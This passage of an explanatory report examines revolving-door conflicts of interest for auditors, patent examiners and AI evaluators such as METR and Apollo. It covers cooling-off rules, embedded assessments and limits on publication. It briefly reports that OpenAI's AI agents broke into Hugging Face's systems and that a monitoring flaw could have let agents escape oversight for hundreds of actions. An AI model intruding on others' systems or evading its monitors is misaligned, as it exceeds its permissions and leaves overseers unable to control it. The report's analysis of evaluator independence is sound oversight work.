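In the 2002 draft by Geiger, North and O'Connell, accruals were unusual only in the year of the hire. That seems to favour a one-year rule, but if the accruals arise because new finance chiefs make large changes in their first year, a wait would only postpone them. In the goodwill experiment by Favere-Marchesi and Emby, audit managers deferred to a former colleague even though he had left long enough before taking the job to comply with section 206. The rule may therefore do more to prevent favours before a move, because an auditor can't expect an immediate reward for them, than to prevent deference afterwards.

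### Recruitment, retention and skill

As of March 2025, 39 American states had passed revolving-door restrictions, according to the Cato Institute. The Institute for Policy Research's *From Politician to Lobbyist* says that politicians usually have to wait one to two years before becoming lobbyists, though Florida now requires six. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) used the laws' different dates to study state legislatures and found that fewer new candidates ran for office after a law passed.

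This is better evidence than a model's prediction that restrictions hurt recruitment, but it concerns legislators rather than assessors. Legislators have to win elections and often have other careers. A young patent examiner or bank examiner may depend more on the prospect of industry work, in which case restrictions would deter more recruits.

The design of a rule can also affect how long people stay. A fixed wait after leaving delays the benefit of leaving, and the Cato Institute suggests this may encourage politicians to remain in office. A ban tied to particular cases can encourage assessors to leave sooner, because each new case they handle adds to the work they are barred from doing later. This might explain the short terms of the commissioners whom Law and Long studied. Early departures would be a serious problem at agencies that already struggle to keep experienced staff, as Lucca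 and colleagues found among bank regulators.

The best evidence that cooling-off rules help is Tenekedjieva's finding that insurance commissioners who later joined the industry became stricter after states tightened their revolving-door laws. Many of these laws let commissioners take industry jobs and restricted only their contact with government, but that contact was much of what insurers were paying for.

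A contact ban is likely to work best where employers mainly want contacts. Where they want technical skill, the ban will do less good, but it will also do less to discourage assessors from learning. With either kind of employer, the case for keeping assessors out of a whole industry for years is weak. Kempf's argument for barring assessors only from joining firms they have recently judged is more convincing.

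Existing rules are also narrow in a less useful way. Texas McCombs notes that cooling-off periods mainly cover direct ties, although loyalties can extend further. It also describes Treasury staff who came from big accounting firms, helped write tax rules that benefited their former clients, and then returned to the accounting firms with promotions and higher pay. A rule covering only the companies they had personally advised might have missed the benefit to their old employers.

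### Other remedies

The earlier hypothetical example of an assessor deciding whether to report a flaw helps compare bans with other remedies. She reports it if (a − b)B + qF is positive. The remedies change b (how much reporting hurts her chance of a job at the firm), B (how much an industry job is worth to her) or q (her chance of being caught if she softens the report).

| Remedy | Change to the example | Sum |
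|---|---|---|
| None | None | −1,000 (softens) |
| Ban on joining the firm she judged | b falls to 0 | 9,000 (reports) |
| Ban on all industry jobs | B falls to 0 | 5,000 (reports) |
| Higher pay as an assessor | B falls to 100,000 | 2,000 (reports) |
| A second reviewer or a look-back review | q rises to 0.2 | 4,000 (reports) |

The narrow ban works best in this example because the assessor still gains from impressing other firms. But a one-year ban would not reduce b to zero, since the firm could wait for her or promise her a job later. The example also assumes that other firms reward toughness. If they all prefer leniency, the broad ban becomes more attractive.

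*Higher pay* makes an industry job less tempting and gives the assessor more to lose if she is caught. It should also help recruitment, which a ban may harm. But it is expensive, because the agency must also pay more to people who would never have left. A raise of $50,000 for each of 1,000 assessors would cost $50 million a year, even if only 30 of them left for industry annually. Higher pay also may not keep people. Law and Long found no clear link between commissioners' salaries and how long they served, though their sample was too small to rule one out.

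*A second reviewer* can catch leniency towards any firm, including one that never hires the assessor. The reviewer needs time, independence and the power to change the result. Patent supervisors often lack the time, and the evaluators who disagreed with Druyun worked for her. It would be cheaper to have someone independently repeat a random sample of decisions without knowing the original results. Assessors would not know which of their decisions will be checked, and the agency would gain a benchmark like the second credit rating that researchers use.

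*Rotation* moves assessors between organizations before they become too close to any of them. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to change every five years. EU law allows the partner seven years and usually requires the company to change its audit firm after ten. The drawback is that each new assessor must learn about the organization from the beginning.

Rotating assessors is less effective against leniency motivated by the hope of a future job. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, assessors can be lenient even though each judges the firm only once. Tabakovic and Wollmann found favouritism among patent examiners even though the near-random assignment of applications makes a long relationship with one firm unlikely.

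Disclosure takes little effort, but it misses assessors who only hope for a job, as Lourie's study of share analysts suggests. Publishing job moves after they happen is more useful. Cornaggia and colleagues used Dodd-Frank's transfer reports to identify analysts who had moved and find inflated ratings. Agencies could then look for such ratings in their own files.

*Look-back reviews* focus on the assessors who move. They can be manageable, since few of the Moody's analysts who joined leading banks had recently rated their new employer's deals. An assessor who knows that a move will trigger a review also has a reason to be careful beforehand. But such a review would miss the leniency that patent examiners showed to firms near their future employers, because those firms never hired the examiners.

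Some judgments are also hard to correct. A rating agency can change a rating in a day, whereas the SEC can't easily reopen a settled lawsuit. The organization that made the original judgment may not want to discover that it was wrong, especially if investors could sue over the mistake. An outside reviewer would have less reason to protect the organization, but would need access to its confidential files.

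## AI evaluators who are hired by AI companies

AI evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and check whether the developer's safeguards would catch either. Some work for governments, such as at the UK's AI Security Institute, and others work for private groups such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Redwood Research and Apollo Research. The companies they assess, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to do much the same work, so evaluators can join them and stay in the same profession.

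No published study appears to link evaluators' findings to the jobs they took later. The evidence comes from individual careers and from the terms on which companies give evaluators access. Research on other assessors suggests what to look for, but AI evaluation differs from those fields in ways that could strengthen or weaken career incentives.

### Moves in both directions

Elizabeth Kelly was the founding director of the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, and is now Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. The institute had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that OpenAI promised the institute early access to its next major model.

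An AI company was a realistic next employer for Kelly, who had headed a body that tested such companies' models. Her move to Anthropic is not evidence that this prospect influenced her work. She had also worked on economic policy in the White House and helped build a financial technology start-up, so Anthropic may have hired her for that experience.

If Kelly took a personal and substantial part in the agreement with Anthropic, the lifetime ban in section 207 would stop her from contacting the government about that agreement on the company's behalf, but not from taking the job.

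Josh Engels moved in the opposite direction, leaving Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in August 2026 after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India (2026). He said he had enjoyed his old job but was worried about companies working towards AI that can improve itself. People who share this worry may care little about an industry salary, but it could also lead some to join a company in the hope of making its models safer.

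Moves like his could lead to the same problem that Kubic and colleagues found at the SEC, where accountants were more likely to miss errors in accounts that their old firms had audited. There is no evidence of this at METR. An evaluation group could reduce the risk by keeping new staff away from reviews of their former employer for a time, as the SEC does, but it would lose their inside knowledge on the reviews where it is most useful.

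Three more people had moved from evaluation organizations to OpenAI by 2026. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued for keeping AI models' written reasoning open to inspection. When it was published, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang were at the UK AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni was at Apollo Research.

These names come from news reports, a staff biography and a list of authors, so they cannot be used to calculate an exit rate like the one for drug reviewers.

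### Three former evaluators dismissed by OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang around the beginning of October 2026. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, gives both sides of the dispute. The company suspected them of leaking information about the design of its models to an outside safety researcher. Balesni says its investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Greenblatt had helped METR investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He denies giving confidential information to the press. METR has since hired him.

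ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) printed a statement in which OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it had fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The statement mentioned a further breach of trust but did not describe it. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company did not give more specific reasons.

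The three AI safety researchers OpenAI fired deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

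OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. But neither account suggests that the three had become more lenient towards AI companies since joining one. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes posts they wrote as employees. Balesni put the chance that AI will kill all humans at more than 10 per cent. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but glad that he was allowed to say so. Wang had signed a petition asking the American government to slow AI development.

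The three show that evaluators do not always go quiet once they join a company. Their candour does not show how they judged OpenAI before they moved, if they judged it at all. They are also unlikely to be typical, because journalists would have no reason to write about a former evaluator who joined OpenAI and said little.

The dismissals may also affect evaluators who have not yet joined an AI company. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, assessors learn what a firm rewards by watching what happens to their predecessors. Evaluators may conclude that OpenAI wants discreet recruits if they believe the three researchers, or only that it is strict about confidential information if they believe the company. Korbak says that people at OpenAI are now afraid to talk to outside groups, which would make assessments harder whichever account is true.

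### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access."

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what the company's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly question those redactions. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need its approval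 to publish.

OpenAI first tried a smaller arrangement, described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several, including one that could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. In November 2026, OpenAI announced further assessments by METR, Apollo, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects the terms.

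| Arrangement | People and time | Contact with company staff | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic encourages staff to share most information | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Two people for three weeks | Some technical staff | A broad summary; the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
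| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Redactions of confidential material, but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team for six weeks | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

An embedded evaluator can find problems that an outsider would miss, but she also spends weeks or months among people who might hire her. Tenekedjieva suggested that exams served as job interviews for insurance commissioners near the end of their terms, and an embedded assessment would give the evaluator and the company much more time to assess each other. Auditors are in a similar position at their clients. But an AI company also learns whether the evaluator is good at finding flaws, and it may want to hire her for that skill.

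Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is inexact because METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic, and because lead bank examiners have a one-year cooling-off rule. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs adds in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have rotating teams of examiners, whereas METR has six people to read everything and design its own tests.

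### Companies that approve their assessors

Unlike patent law firms, AI companies can choose who assesses them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reasons to check people who will see its secrets, but this screening also means that OpenAI helps decide whether its own assessor has a conflict of interest.

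The power to choose its evaluators gives a company influence over an evaluator's present career as well as her next one. If it finds her difficult, it could turn her down for the next assessment, which matters even if she doesn't want a job there. Nothing published suggests that a company has done this, but an evaluator who thinks it possible would still have a reason to be agreeable.

Company approval would also create a selection effect if OpenAI approved only evaluators who already thought well of it. Their reports would be mild, and some of them would probably take jobs there later, whether or not the prospect of a job had influenced them.

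OpenAI also controls much of the evaluators' contact with its staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects to this restriction because employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

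Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation cannot be truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what the investigation covers. That is a fair criticism of the terms, but it is a separate problem from the revolving door, because an evaluator with no interest in an industry job would face the same limits.

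### Reports that the company sees first

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, describes a dispute over who controls evaluators' reports. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sources told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought strict control over publication as late as 5 October 2026, because they were worried about their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not ask to approve the full text.

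Readers of a mild published report may not be able to tell whether the evaluator found little, was lenient with the company or had her strongest evidence redacted.

Some of the missing material exists. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the METR and Redwood pilot, though the public saw only a summary. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If a member of the team later joined OpenAI, someone with access to these documents could do a look-back review. But the committee belongs to the organization that would have hired her, so an outside reviewer would be more convincing.

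Evaluators also disclose some of their own limits. Transluce plans to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. In 2026, METR released the original and updated versions of one review of Anthropic's work, with an appendix on the differences. Such records make it easier to see when a conclusion was weakened, though they don't show who wanted the change.

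Restricting publication also affects evaluators' careers. Kempf argued that the prospect of a job improves an assessor's work when outsiders can see that work. If OpenAI reads the full 61-page report and its competitors read only a summary, OpenAI knows much more than they do about how good the evaluators are. OpenAI is then better placed to recruit the evaluators, who have more reason to care about its opinion in particular.

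### Few employers, high pay and shares

Assessors are less tempted to favour one firm when many others could hire them. Patent examiners can look for work at hundreds of law firms, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes these companies as a tightly connected group that recruits from the same small pool of researchers.

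In the invented example of an assessor who has found a flaw, her sum is still (a − b)B + qF, where b is 0.05, B is $200,000 and qF is $5,000. Suppose reporting the flaw also raises her chance of a job by half a percentage point at every other company that might hire her, so that a depends on the number of those companies.

| Other possible employers | a | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Nine | 0.045 | 4,000 (reports) |
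| Four | 0.020 | −1,000 (softens) |
| One | 0.005 | −4,000 (softens) |

An evaluator with fewer employers to impress has less reason to be tough. But if companies liked to hire people who had exposed a competitor's weaknesses, she could become too harsh on the competitor. This risk is plausible, since Lourie found that share analysts became more pessimistic about other companies before joining one they had covered.

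High pay strengthens an evaluator's incentive in whichever direction it already points. Axios reports that a small group of AI researchers can command extraordinary pay, though it does not give separate figures for evaluators. If the industry job in the example were worth $2 million more to her than her present one, the sum with four other employers would fall from −1,000 to −55,000, and a penalty that might deter a bank examiner would hardly matter. But if the company barely objected to a bad report, so that b was 0.01, the same pay would raise the sum to 25,000.

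Some researchers also want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public. An evaluator who wanted such shares would have the motive Charles-Cadogan describes for tolerating risk.

An evaluator's conflict of interest is sharpest after she agrees terms with an AI company and before she starts work there, when the number of shares in her offer may already be fixed. Suppose she expects $1 million in shares. If the number of shares depends on the price on the day she joins, a critical report that lowers the price by 10 per cent beforehand costs her nothing, because she gets more shares. If the company has already fixed the number, the same report costs her $100,000.

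An evaluator who already owned shares in the company she assesses would have a financial conflict of interest throughout her work. Anthropic expects its evaluators to be independent, for instance by holding no shares in the company and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Such a rule removes a present financial interest, but an evaluator could still hope to get shares later.

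### Which findings a company would reward

AI companies need people who can find flaws in models and monitoring systems. This favours the human capital hypothesis, since an evaluator who misses obvious problems gives companies little reason to hire her. In the METR and Redwood pilot, researchers found weaknesses that OpenAI says it has since patched in its production safeguards.

A company has a clearer reason to hire an evaluator who finds a weakness its engineers can fix in a week than one who concludes that it should delay a profitable model. The prospect of a job could therefore encourage evaluators to look hard for technical faults but discourage them from drawing the conclusions that would cost the company the most. Platt's research on SEC lawyers raises a similar concern.

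An evaluator can also be lenient by leaving things out. In its November 2026 assessment, METR will set its own priorities and decide how to search for bad behaviour within the training run that OpenAI has selected. It needs this freedom because a company could prepare for a fixed set of tests. But suppose an evaluator finds six serious faults in two weeks and would find two more in a third week. If she stops after the second, everything in her report is true, but readers can't tell that she would have found more. POGO raised the same problem about lawsuits that the SEC never brought.

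Evaluators are hard to compare because they are free to choose where to look, and two honest teams can choose differently. OpenAI's four assessors also have mostly different questions, so there is no equivalent of a second credit rating. METR is studying OpenAI's largest training run of a particular type, Apollo is asking whether models could covertly work against their developers, Transluce is examining the company's own tests, and Goodfire is analysing the insides of models.

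The number of assessments is also very small. METR's *Updates* lists ten reviews and tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's work between October 2025 and early November 2026, seven of them on Anthropic. Even Tabakovic and Wollmann's very large sample seems to have included only 171 applications from examiners' future employers. No statistical method could detect a modest favour to a future employer in ten reports, especially when several people contributed to them.

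### Pressure from the need for access

An evaluation group depends on AI companies for access, regardless of its staff's career plans. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. Credit rating agencies depend on issuers, which raises a similar concern.

METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgments about drafting, editing and redaction in their report on the Hugging Face incident. The report followed three visits to OpenAI, six days in total, and they received a more complete set of records only on the last visit. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from the company, but they stood by their findings and praised the access they had eventually received.

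This admission is direct evidence of a motive, but the motive concerned evaluators' future access rather than anyone's job prospects. If researchers found that people who joined OpenAI had written gentle reports about it, they would need to check whether colleagues who stayed at METR or Redwood had been just as gentle for the sake of access.

Depending on a company for access has not stopped evaluators from criticizing it publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models' ability to automate research posed very little risk of catastrophe, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the highest level of access in its new system. This one case suggests that an evaluator can seriously criticize a company and keep its access. But by then Anthropic had publicly promised to admit outside evaluators,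 and excluding a well-known critic would have been embarrassing. A less prominent group might not have the same protection.

New evaluators may have the most to lose by displeasing a company. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by firms it has not worked with before, and said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. A company has sensible reasons to start cautiously with a new partner, but an evaluator whose future access and freedom depend on the company's opinion of its latest report has an incentive to write one the company will like.

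Money can create a similar dependence. OpenAI is not paying Transluce, but it will cover the cost of computing and provide equipment. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that AI companies had given METR computing credits as well as non-public access. METR has since raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. That money should make it easier for METR to refuse companies' help and pay staff well, though it must also fund METR's research.

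An AI company can also try to buy an entire assessor. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down. If the sale had gone through, all of Goodfire's employees would have joined an assessed organization at once. Rules that restrict individuals' later jobs usually don't cover acquisitions.

### Conflict rules and later jobs

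The rules for AI evaluators depend on who employs them. An evaluator at a federal body who discusses a job with OpenAI while testing its models could be committing a crime under section 208. The law does not apply to a METR or Apollo employee who does the same, so any restriction has to come from her employer, her contract or the company she is assessing. The KPMG leaks exposed the same gap in the law's coverage at the PCAOB.

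Civil servants at the UK's AI Security Institute are subject to the Business Appointment Rules, which mainly restrict lobbying. Such rules suit AI evaluators poorly, because a company that hires one to monitor its models wants her technical skill and has little need for her to lobby former colleagues.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not explain what that means in practice. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. That month, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators. According to The Indian Express, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. These conditions would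 protect evaluators who criticize a company, but would not stop them from applying for a job there.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols. Whether a cooling-off period helps depends on which jobs it covers. One designed to protect an evaluator's judgment would bar her from joining the company she had assessed. Companies worry that embedded evaluators will take their secrets to rivals, and Reuters reports that they have discussed stopping people from working at two AI companies at once. A cooling-off period designed to protect those secrets might instead bar the evaluator from joining a competitor.

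The first kind could make favouritism worse. If the evaluator in the example could not work for any competitor, the company she was judging would be the only one that could offer her an industry job. Then *a* would fall to zero and her sum would drop from −1,000 to −5,000. Barring her from that company instead would raise the sum to 9,000. A rule that barred her from both that company and its competitors would act like a ban on all industry jobs.

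Kempf's distinction between narrow and broad bans is also harder to apply with so few companies. Suppose five companies might hire an evaluator and she has assessed three of them in the past year. A ban on joining any company she has recently assessed would rule out 60 per cent of her possible employers. If she specialized in one company, the ban would rule out only 20 per cent, but she would have less experience of how other companies work and might grow closer to the people she assessed.

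One practical compromise would be to bar evaluators who led an embedded assessment at a company from joining it for a year, with a shorter ban or a look-back review for those who played a minor part. The company could agree to this in the contract that gives the evaluators access. This would be easier to enforce than a promise from each evaluator, because there are only a few companies to watch.

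Evaluators should also disclose job talks as soon as they begin, and evaluation groups could copy the federal rule on job approaches. Such a rule would miss an evaluator who only hoped for an offer, but colleagues in a small group might notice that she was looking for a job and mention it if they felt able to.

### A small pool of experts

Some AI safety campaigners argue that evaluation groups are not really independent, because their staff have worked at AI companies, know the people who run them and share many of their beliefs. Evaluators and AI companies also work closely together. For example, a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues had 41 authors, including 11 who worked at the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo or Redwood and 22 who worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

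Writing a paper together does not make an evaluator lenient, and this paper was about keeping models open to monitoring, a subject on which evaluators and companies have good reason to cooperate. But research on cultural capture suggests that social ties can affect judgment even when nobody wants a new job. Comparing evaluators who join companies with those who don't would not reveal any bias that the whole field shares.

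Defenders reply that few people outside this community know how to test an advanced AI model. An outsider might be harder to win over, but could also miss a serious fault or mistake a harmless result for a dangerous one. The careers of Engels, Korbak and Balesni suggest that companies and evaluators want the same people. Defenders also want critics to point to particular decisions rather than infer bias from friendships and past jobs.

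Requiring proof of bias is fair when accusing an individual, but it is too high a standard for designing rules. Section 208 applies whether or not an official's decision was biased, because the public can rarely see what influenced it. This reasoning applies more strongly to AI evaluators, because their evidence is often confidential and few outsiders can check their conclusions.

The shortage of experts is a reason to avoid long bans. If evaluators had to wait several years before joining an AI company, some of the best candidates would go straight to a company instead. Those who did become evaluators might also lose touch with how the newest models work. Training people from other fields, such as security testing and financial auditing, would reduce the shortage, although they would need time to learn. Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.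 Staff at a large consultancy can pursue careers outside AI companies, but the consultancy may want to sell those companies other services, a conflict of interest familiar in auditing.
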